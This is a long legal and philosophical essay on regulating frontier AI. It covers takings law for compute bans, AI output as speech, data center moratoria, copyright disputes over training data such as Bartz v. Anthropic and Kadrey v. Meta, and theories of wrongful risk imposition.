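The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the same rule binds the states. If a government seizes a data center, it has to pay. A regulation is harder to classify because the owner keeps the property and loses only some of its uses. The Supreme Court decided in 1922 that a regulation is also a taking if it goes "too far", but it has never given a simple formula for deciding when one does.

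An older case strongly favors governments. Peter Mugler owned a brewery in Kansas when the state banned making beer for sale. The building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that Kansas owed him no compensation, because a state does not take property when it forbids a use it has validly judged harmful to public health, morals or safety.

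Courts decide most modern disputes under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and the city refused permission because the station was a landmark. The Court ruled for the city after considering how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested, and the character of the government's action. It considered the whole property, including the working station, not just the airspace where the tower would have gone.

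A landowner has a stronger claim when a rule removes all economically beneficial use. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court said that a state must compensate an owner for such a total loss unless its existing property and nuisance law already prohibited the use. The Court gave the example of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government can order the plant's removal without compensating the owner, even if the land has no other profitable use. The example is relevant here because the plant has not hurt anyone and may never do so.

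Courts have sometimes used nuisance law to stop dangers before they caused harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste, largely on expert evidence about what might happen. The majority relied on a high probability of serious injury. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. Whether courts could use nuisance law against catastrophic AI risk may depend on which view they adopt, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing millions of people is not a high probability.

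### A ban on training above a set size

Suppose Congress prohibits training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company owns the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example. Its planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is now illegal. The cluster cost about $7.3 billion, based on the cost per chip that Epoch AI modeled for Colossus. The cluster can still run existing models, serve paying tenants or train a slightly smaller model for 29 days instead of 35, but suppose the ban lowers its value by 30%, or about $2.2 billion.

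*Lucas* wouldn't help the company, because its chips still have profitable uses. The Court also said in *Lucas* that owners of personal property, meaning things other than land, should expect that new regulation of commerce might make that property worthless. Under *Penn Central*, courts have rarely if ever awarded compensation for a loss of 30%, and Mugler got nothing for a loss of 75%. The company could hardly claim that regulation upset its reliance on existing law, because its own executives had been warning about the technology. The ban is also a general safety rule, under which the government acquires nothing for itself.

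The developer's best reply is about fairness. The Court has said the takings clause exists to stop government from making a few people bear burdens that the whole public should bear. If everyone on Earth is safer because three companies gave up their largest projects, perhaps everyone should pay. The government can answer that it is only stopping the companies from endangering other people, and that nobody is entitled to payment for that. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the *Lucas* opinion, doubted that courts can separate preventing a harm from securing a benefit, since an official can usually describe the same rule either way. His criticism is fair when a rule preserves a beach view, but it is much weaker when the harm is people's deaths.

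Whether the government owes compensation depends on what it restricts or takes. If it took over a developer's cluster to train its own models, it would owe compensation. It might also owe compensation if it made a developer hand over secret weights, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A ban on releasing a finished model would probably require no compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court let Congress prohibit the sale of eagle feathers that traders already owned, since the traders could still keep and exhibit them. A company that rents its chips from someone else could claim only the value of its lease, which may be small if the company can leave on 90 days' notice.

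Even a developer that won a takings challenge to a ban on training would normally get compensation rather than permission to train. In Hohfeld's terms, the takings clause gives an owner a claim to payment but no immunity from the ban.

European human rights law gives governments similar freedom to restrict property. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions but lets states control how property is used when this serves the general interest. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a measure strikes a fair balance between the owner and the community. States must normally compensate owners for taking their property, but often not for controlling its use. In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), the court let Sweden revoke a gravel-digging permit to protect nature, without full compensation. The Convention also obliges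 states to protect life. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found Turkey at fault after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people, because officials had known of the danger and done too little. The US Constitution imposes no comparable general duty to protect people from private dangers.

### Computing as speech

A free speech claim could do more for a developer, because the First Amendment can invalidate a law. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but US export rules required a license. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code can be protected expression and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. But another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

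A defender of computing can extend this argument to AI. Training turns information into new information, and the model then produces text. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the state may not single out newspapers' ink and paper for a special tax, so perhaps it also may not ration the chips that people use to produce text.

The analogy has limits because code also makes machines do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. Nobody can read a trillion weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code. A limit on the number of operations is also neutral about content, since it treats a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry alike. Under the intermediate test that courts usually apply to neutral rules, a law must serve an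 important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

Rules about what a model may produce are harder to defend as neutral, because a ban on instructions for making a pathogen, for example, restricts particular content. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that strict scrutiny still shouldn't apply. He reasons that a model has no constitutional rights, and that its text doesn't communicate its developer's ideas, because the developer built it to produce almost any text and never thought of most of what it writes. A child's remarks likewise don't communicate her parents' ideas. Nor, he argues, is the user who asked the question the author. Salib accepts that people use AI to speak and to learn, so he would apply intermediate scrutiny.

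Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson took the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), stressing that readers have a right to receive information whoever or whatever wrote it. Developers also train their models to adopt a tone and refuse certain requests, which looks a little like editing. Salib is more convincing about authorship, because setting general guidelines for a billion conversations is very different from saying what is in them. The reader's interest is harder to dismiss. It is a good objection to a law that stops a chatbot from criticizing the president, but a much weaker one to a law against supplying a working recipe for a pathogen. Neither position gives developers much of an argument against a neutral limit on training.

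### What governments have restricted so far

The federal government has already restricted advanced models without buying or seizing anything. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). An executive order earlier that June had called for voluntary government access to new models before release and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

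Anthropic kept its weights and chips during the 19-day interruption, so a takings claim would have been weak. The episode raises more concern about how much discretion officials have. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, as Bernstein did, but it may have little chance to contest the evidence before it has to comply. Someone can accept that government may stop a dangerous model and still object to the lack of these procedural protections.

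Another rule covers rented chips. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The data center's owner keeps the chips but can't freely choose who rents them.

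Local governments have focused on data center buildings. Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 in May 2026 for a moratorium on new data centers. One developer sued in federal court, saying in *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) that it had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on a planned 1,235-megawatt site. It sought $100 million on the theory that the moratorium was a taking of its property, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The county repealed the moratorium within weeks and adopted an approval process instead. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) took the repeal as a sign that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects altogether. No court ruled on whether the moratorium was a taking. It might well not have been, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically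 a taking.

Montana counties are restricting data centers despite the Right to Compute Act. The Flathead Beacon reported that one county used interim zoning to impose a one-year moratorium, which its attorney, John Hart, said it could extend for a second year but not make permanent. A company could argue that the Act forbids the moratorium. The county could reply that it is preventing nuisances, which the Act allows, but it would have to explain why a complete pause was the narrowest way to do so. In Yellowstone County, residents want to vote on data centers directly. KXLF's *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in on legality* reports that county commissioners have asked a court whether residents may do so, after the Montana Supreme Court found that a citizens' initiative can't override a county's authority over land use.

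Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 data center measures that states had adopted in their 2026 sessions by the end of July, 16 of which imposed new regulations. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Bernard found that the state bills dealt with matters such as electricity and zoning and almost never with concerns about AI itself, though those concerns were common among activists. Safety laws for AI developers are a separate body of legislation. In Congress, however, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data center construction until the country adopts comprehensive AI safety laws.

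A newer federal bill from Representative Debbie Dingell follows the states' approach. It would make a data center's permit depend partly on whether the developer covers the costs it creates for the power grid and the environment (Edwards, 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*). Nearby residents could comment before officials decided on the permit. The proposal would help a family whose electricity bill might rise, but not people far away who might be harmed by a model trained at the site.

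## Does it matter how the training data were obtained?

Developers have a weaker claim to much of their training data than to their chips. They usually buy or rent chips from someone entitled to sell or lease them. But they have copied a great deal of text and images from the internet without asking, and some have downloaded books from pirate libraries. Many of the people who made those works, or whom the data describe, say the models were built on something taken from them.

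### How data differ from machines

Any number of people can use copies of the same book at once, but they can't all use the same chip capacity. The owner of a stolen server no longer has it, while an author still has her novel after a company copies it. Her complaint has to be about something else, such as losing sales, a license fee or control over her work.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical listings, however much work it had put into collecting them. A developer that trains a model on a biography may therefore use every fact in it, but to get those facts it has to copy the biographer's sentences, which are protected.

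Different parties can hold different rights in the same file. Suppose a subscription website publishes an interview with a nurse about her illness. The publisher owns the copyright, the site's terms forbid subscribers from feeding its articles to an AI system, and European data protection law gives the nurse rights over information about her health. The publisher can sell a developer a license to the text, but it can't waive the nurse's rights.

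### What a developer holds

| How the developer got the data | What it holds | What other people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped from websites | Copies, and whatever freedom to use them the law's exceptions allow | Copyright; claims under any website terms the developer accepted; personal data rights |
| Licensed | Permission for the uses named in the contract | Copyright and all other uses; the rights of people shown or described |
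| Purchased | The paper book or other physical copy | Copyright in the text |
| Supplied by users | A license under the terms of service, if those terms cover training | The user's copyright; other people's rights in anything the user pasted in; personal data rights |

Licenses can be narrower than they sound. *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes the licensing deal that Getty Images announced with OpenAI in June 2026 as a display agreement. Permission to show a photograph to users is not, by itself, permission to train on it. Users can license only what is theirs, so someone who pastes a friend's medical letter into a chatbot can't consent on the friend's behalf.

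### Fair use in the American courts

American law allows copying a copyrighted work without permission if the use is "fair." Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to allow a "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose instead of substituting for the original.

The Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) describes how Anthropic got its books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies that it knew were pirated. Later, worried about the legal risk, it bought millions of print books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned copies into a central library, which it planned to keep forever, and copied selections for training.

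Judge William Alsup assessed each use separately. He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair, even assuming that the models had memorized the books almost word for word. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users infringing text. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), Alsup also called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a developer trains on the copies at once and then discards them. He didn't need to decide the case on that basis, since Anthropic had kept its copies.

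Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Authors and publishers will get about $3,000 per book and have claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). As of November, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of November 23, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The total is only slightly more than one month's rent under Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX, though insurance didn't cover all of it, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

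Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the Northern District of California, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was mainly worried about "market dilution." A model trained on romance novels could produce endless competing ones, which would reduce human authors' sales and their incentive to write, even if it never copied a sentence.

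Alsup had dismissed a similar worry by comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing books. Chhabria rejected the analogy because one person with a model can produce countless books with very little effort. He is right that scale affects authors' incomes. But the authors in his case offered no evidence that Llama was diluting the market for their books, so he had to rule for Meta.

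Chhabria rejected the plaintiffs' claim to lost license fees for a different reason. In any fair use case, the copyright owner could have charged for the disputed use, so if lost fees counted as market harm, the owner would always win on the question of market harm. The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* took the opposite view and counted harm to the potential market for AI training data, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains.

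The two California judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria thought Meta's downloads had the same transformative purpose as the training they were for, while Alsup treated acquiring and keeping the books as something Anthropic had to justify separately. Alsup's approach is more convincing here, because a good purpose for reading a book doesn't usually excuse taking it without paying, and Anthropic later showed that a developer could buy books in bulk.

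*Kadrey* is unfinished. In July 2026 Chhabria made the authors suing Meta wait to appeal so that a higher court could consider the issue together with other cases, as Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports. The authors also say that Meta illegally distributed books, because the file-sharing network it used makes people who download files upload them to others. Meta replies that the uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*. The hearing on that claim is set for February 25, 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

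### A developer that competed directly

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Ross wanted to build a search tool to rival Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions themselves. To build its tool, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 practice questions with answers, and the contractor based many of the questions on headnotes.

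On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. Its tool showed users only passages from the free judicial opinions, so a developer can lose even when nothing protected reaches its customers.

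*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) made the argument in its title for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a form of words if there are very few ways to express the idea. The ruling is a poor guide to cases about chatbots that do thousands of different jobs, because Ross's tool did only one job, which Westlaw already did. It is a more serious threat to a developer that trains on news articles and sells news summaries.

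Thomson Reuters sued Ross for interfering with a contract as well as for copyright infringement. It argued that Ross had turned to the contractor after failing to get a license, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts.

### The European opt-out and the memorization dispute

European Union law lets copyright owners opt out in advance of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. The standard way to reserve it for online works is a machine-readable notice. Research organizations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these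 reservations.

The opt-out rule favors developers more than a rule requiring permission first, because it lets them use work unless the owner objects. A large publisher can easily add a notice to its website, but a retired poet may not know that the rule exists, and a notice on her own site doesn't mark the copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, persuaded a Munich court in November 2025 that this exception did not protect OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model contained copies of the lyrics, and that storing lyrics in a model goes beyond analyzing them. OpenAI could appeal, so the judgment was not final.

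In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the American music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared a model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered form. They applied American fair use law to the training in the United States and still found against Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs. Suno has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

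England's High Court took nearly the opposite view of models a few days before the OpenAI ruling. Getty sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Getty argued instead that Stability was importing an infringing copy by supplying the model there. The judge rejected that argument because the model did not store the photographs, though Getty won a narrow trademark point about watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed Getty's appeal, which the Court of Appeal was due to hear in November 2026.

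If model weights contain copies of copyrighted works, a copyright owner can object wherever someone copies or offers the model. Otherwise, a developer can train in a country with lenient rules and sell the model in a strict one. The technical evidence suggests that both courts could be right about the models before them, because models memorize some works, especially ones repeated often in the training data, and keep only general patterns from most others.

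Developers may also be liable for what a model produces, whatever its weights contain. An adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in November that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

### Who has a moral claim to the data?

Authors can appeal to Locke's idea that labor gives people a claim to what they make, and the evidence in *Bartz* supports their case. Anthropic valued books for their good writing, and without the books it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. The company benefited from the authors' work roughly as an employer benefits from an employee's.

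It is much harder to say how much of the model authors' labor entitles them to. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has wasted the juice. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 150 million of a training set of 20 trillion. If the developer earned $10 billion from the model and divided all of it among authors by length of text, the novelist would get about $65. That probably undervalues good prose, and authors as a group contribute far more than the loss of any one author's work would suggest. But the developer's engineers also worked on the model, so the labor theory supports a payment to authors much better than it supports their owning the model.

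People can have a claim over their personal data, based on consent, even if they did no work to produce it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that the ordinary idea of consent works badly for AI. People can't agree to uses they don't know about, and scraping gives them no notice. Even those who do agree can't foresee what a model will generate. For example, a system trained on a voice actor's audiobooks may be able to imitate the actor endorsing a politician. People are also supposed to be able to withdraw consent, but removing one person's influence from a trained model may require retraining it.

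A right to refuse every use of information about oneself would be too strong, because it would let a minister veto a critical biography. European law lets companies process personal data without consent on some grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The claim to refuse is strongest for private messages, health records and imitations of a person's face or voice, and weakest for a public figure's public acts.

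Against both kinds of claim, some people argue that published culture is a shared resource. Novelists learn from earlier novelists without paying them, and copyright expires so that the work eventually belongs to the public. On this view, a model learns from published work as readers always have. The argument is strong for facts, styles and old books. It doesn't cover private messages, which nobody published. It is also hard to reconcile with training on the shared resource, then keeping the weights secret and charging for access. Someone who takes the argument seriously should expect developers to give something back, perhaps through open models, taxes or payments to a fund for writers.

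### What would put a wrongful taking right?

Besides just acquisition and just transfer, Nozick's theory has a principle of rectification, which calls for correcting past injustices in how people came to hold things. He admitted he had no full theory of it, but suggested estimating what people would have held without the injustice and moving holdings toward that.

*Bartz* provides unusually good evidence for such an estimate. Anthropic could have bought the books, as it later did, and Alsup thought it might have reached licensing agreements with publishers if it had continued the talks it began in 2024. Most authors would have received nothing if Anthropic had bought second-hand copies from the start, but they might have received hundreds or thousands of dollars each if it had licensed the books. A payment of $3,000 a book therefore looks generous as compensation for a lost sale, and fair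 or even low as a license fee. It doesn't account for the head start Anthropic gained by not waiting, which may have been worth much more to the company than the books.

Courts faced a similar problem in older property cases, when someone turned another person's materials into something more valuable. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man cut timber worth about $25 on someone else's land and made it into barrel hoops worth about $700. The Michigan Supreme Court held that he could keep the hoops and pay for the timber if he had honestly believed he had permission, but that a deliberate thief could not. By analogy, a developer that reasonably relied on fair use would keep its model and pay for the works it used, while one that knowingly used pirated books would have a weaker claim to keep its model. The analogy fails when it comes to handing over the property, because a landowner could take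 the hoops, but one model could not be handed to half a million authors.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In Europe, the board of national data protection authorities said in 2024 that a regulator could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data, if milder measures were not enough.

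These remedies stop a company from profiting by breaking the rules first and paying later, but they would be far more disruptive for a frontier model. The developer would have to delete the weights and train again without the disputed material. At the rate in Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX, renting chips for the five-week run in the earlier example would cost about $440 million. Developers also use older models to write training data for newer ones, so an order might have to cover several generations. If the developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

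Copyright owners are more likely to get money than to have a model deleted. Chhabria noted that a developer that loses on fair use will often have to pay for a license, and will have to stop only if it can't or won't pay. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it downloaded but not its models. Payment without deleting the model seems right for most published books, since their owners were willing to sell and the developer could have trained much the same model lawfully. Deleting the model is more appropriate when the people concerned would have refused at any price, or were children who could not validly agree. In those cases the developer could not have trained the model lawfully, so payment wouldn't put those people in the position they should have been in.

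### Clean data and dangerous models

How a developer obtained its training data doesn't determine how dangerous its model is. Suppose a developer buys a license from every author, gets informed consent from everyone the data describe, and trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The authors have no complaint, but the public is in as much danger as if the developer had stolen the data. The authors could not waive a duty the developer owes to the public. Now suppose a company trains a spelling checker on pirated novels. It has wronged the novelists, but the checker endangers no one.

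A developer that takes data it has no right to wrongs the people whose data it took. If it also wrongs anyone by creating a dangerous model, those people are the ones exposed to the danger, and they usually have no connection with the data. Neither group's claim depends on the other's. The $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to authors therefore doesn't make its models safer or justify any risk they create.

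The *content* of the data can still affect the danger. Leaving out papers on how to make viruses more transmissible may make a model safer by limiting what it can do. This is a reason to leave them out whether or not the developer has a license for them.

A large enough damages award or a deletion order could slow AI developers down, so people worried about catastrophic risk may want to support copyright suits. But copyright owners generally want to be paid, and once they are, the training can continue. The suits also wouldn't affect a developer that had bought all its data, however dangerous its model.

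How a company got its data can, however, be evidence about how far to trust the company. Anthropic downloaded books it knew were pirated, partly to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog." An inspector could reasonably ask a company with that history for more proof that it hadn't taken similar shortcuts with its safety tests. If the inspector then found the tests sound, the piracy would be no further reason to call the model dangerous.

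## When does exposing people to a risk wrong them?

If the company trains the model its executives fear and nobody gets hurt, the company can argue that nobody has grounds for complaint. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. Philosophers disagree about whether it can violate someone's rights by itself.

The builders of the first atomic bomb took a gamble of this sort. Before the test in July 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of the physicists thought it wouldn't, and three of them studied the question more closely. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that in their report, dated 1946, the three still described further work as "highly desirable". The people in charge of the test didn't know what physicists know now, that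 the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

### The problem of paralysis

If people have a right against every risk that others impose on them, then driving wrongs every pedestrian on the route, and flying wrongs everyone under the flight path. If they have a right only against actual harm, then the bomb's builders wronged nobody, and neither does a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and hits an empty chamber.

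Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that Lockean theories of natural rights, when applied to pollution, restrict far more freedom than their defenders want. He argued that these theories may also be too permissive about unwanted risks that never cause damage.

If people had a right against every risk, anyone who respected it could hardly do anything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Limiting the right to catastrophic risks doesn't solve it because, as Häggström notes, even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start a world war. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two responses. One is that only risks above some threshold violate rights. The other is that people may sometimes infringe a right but owe compensation when they do.

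### Stopping only direct threats

The American libertarian economist Murray Rothbard avoided the problem of paralysis because he thought the law should leave most risks alone. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard (1982) would prohibit only a concrete, physical invasion of someone's body or property. He considered "harm" too vague a standard because it would cover winning away another man's fiancée or selling a better razor blade than a competitor, and he thought neither should be grounds for a lawsuit. A threat justifies force only when it is imminent and the person making it has taken some overt step, so neither a vague threat about the future nor merely possessing a weapon is enough.

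Rothbard could still condemn the man with the revolver, because holding a gun to someone's head is a direct threat. A training run, by contrast, targets no particular person, and any attack might come months later, if at all. On his view, an engineer who spits at a passer-by commits battery, but if the engineer instead trains a model with a one-in-ten chance of killing that passer-by, others may have no right to stop the training by force.

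Rothbard had a serious reason for limiting defensive force to imminent threats. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he warned that if vague, future threats also justified force, they could excuse any sort of tyranny. But his rule protects people only if they have time to act after a threat becomes imminent and before it causes harm. A gunman usually has to raise his gun before he fires, but a dangerous model might give no such warning, and copies of its weights could be on thousands of machines before anyone noticed a threat.

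### Nozick on prohibition and price

Nozick asked why the law prohibits anything, instead of letting people act as they like and pay for any damage afterwards, a question economists often skip.

Part of his answer is that people would be afraid. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it was worth it. But if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm next month, and I'll give you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month afraid. Paying the victims would not compensate the people who were afraid but never attacked. Secrecy wouldn't remove the fear either, because people who know that secret attacks are allowed have reason to be afraid all the time.

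Compensation that only restores the victim to their earlier position leaves the whole gain with the person who acted without asking. If the two had bargained first, the victim could have held out for a share. Some injuries may also be beyond any payment. In those cases, a rule that allows an act only if the actor compensates the victim amounts to a ban.

Nozick did not want to prohibit every act that the victim has not agreed to, because sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or finding out would cost more than the act is worth. He also recognized that risk made his theory of rights much harder to apply. A single act might carry too small a risk of harm to cause fear, while thousands of such acts together are dangerous.

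One obvious rule is that an act violates someone's rights when the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed threshold. Nozick objected that, in the natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold couldn't be more than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is an expected loss of a penny, so the rule would prohibit many ordinary activities. Nozick admitted that he could find no principled way to set the threshold.

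He wrote that a community can prohibit a risky act, allow it if the actor pays anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if the actor pays everyone who faced the risk. He thought the last option was the fairest but would usually cost far too much to administer.

### What a barred developer is owed

Prohibiting a risky act can also be unfair, because the person might never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. Some epileptics would drive all their lives without an accident, and banning them from driving makes their lives much harder in a society that depends on cars. Nozick concluded that the people who gain safety from the ban must compensate them for this disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis.

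But Nozick thought it obvious that neighbors owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using a very risky and efficient process. The manufacturer loses his most profitable option but keeps others. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who stop a risky activity owe payment only for a disadvantage compared with the normal situation.

Suppose a government bars the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster from doing its largest training run. The chips still have other profitable uses, so the company is in the same position as the manufacturer. On Nozick's principle, the public owes it no compensation, even if the cluster loses 30% of its value.

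The company might describe its activity more broadly, arguing that nearly everyone runs software, so a ban on this run interferes with a normal part of life, as a driving ban does. Nozick anticipated this argument, noting that Russian roulette could be described as just a more dangerous way of "having fun". He therefore asked how badly off the ban leaves someone, whatever the activity is called. He allowed that someone with no other way to earn a living might deserve compensation. An engineer who could do no other work might qualify, but a company with billions of dollars' worth of reusable chips wouldn't.

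The company also couldn't demand whatever its restraint is worth to the public. Nozick compared this kind of demand to a protection racket, whose customers pay for something they would have had if the racketeers didn't exist. Eight billion people might together pay trillions of dollars to avoid a deadly model, but that doesn't entitle a developer to the money.

Nozick's principle covers what people owe after they prohibit a risk, but not which risks they may prohibit. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, considered Nozick's whole solution "radically mistaken" and traced the mistake to Nozick's starting point, a state of nature without government. This criticism has some merit, since Nozick conceded that when many small risks add up to a large one, nobody in a state of nature has the right to choose whose activity must stop.

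### A right against high risk

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people have a right not to be harmed by others, even by accident. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she considered a man who clears his land by throwing a log into the highway. A neighbor who walks that way every morning sees the log in time to avoid tripping. The man put the neighbor at some risk. He also created a risk for someone in Hong Kong who might have flown in and walked down the same road. It would be strange to say he had infringed the rights of everyone, anywhere, who could have tripped.

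Thomson also doubted the narrower High-Risk Thesis, which says that people have a right only against *high* risks. The neighbor might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, each with its own probability, so there is no single harm or size of risk to compare with a threshold. She thought Russian roulette was wrong simply because it imposes a high risk without a good reason. On this account, we can say that the gunman acts wrongly without having to say that he infringes the sleeping man's rights.

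McCarthy replied in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that rights are mainly about consent, compensation, self-defense and punishment, and that all of these apply to risks. For example, a potential victim can make some risks permissible by agreeing to them. It is hard to see why his agreement in particular should matter if none of his rights are at stake.

McCarthy therefore argued that people have a right against every risk, however small, but that rights are not absolute, so imposing a risk can still be permissible. Someone who suddenly needs a drug to survive may take a dose from a neighbor who has plenty and is away on vacation, and pay later. This infringes the neighbor's property right, but it is permissible because the good sufficiently outweighs the burden. The burden of a risk is the harm discounted by its probability, so a little good is enough to justify a country drive,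 while no ordinary benefit would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. On this view, a dangerous training run gives every resident of Lisbon a claim against the company, which then has to show that the good is large enough.

The objection to this view is that it makes rights too easy to override. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbor. If wanting toast is enough to justify infringing the neighbor's right, the right can't be very strong.

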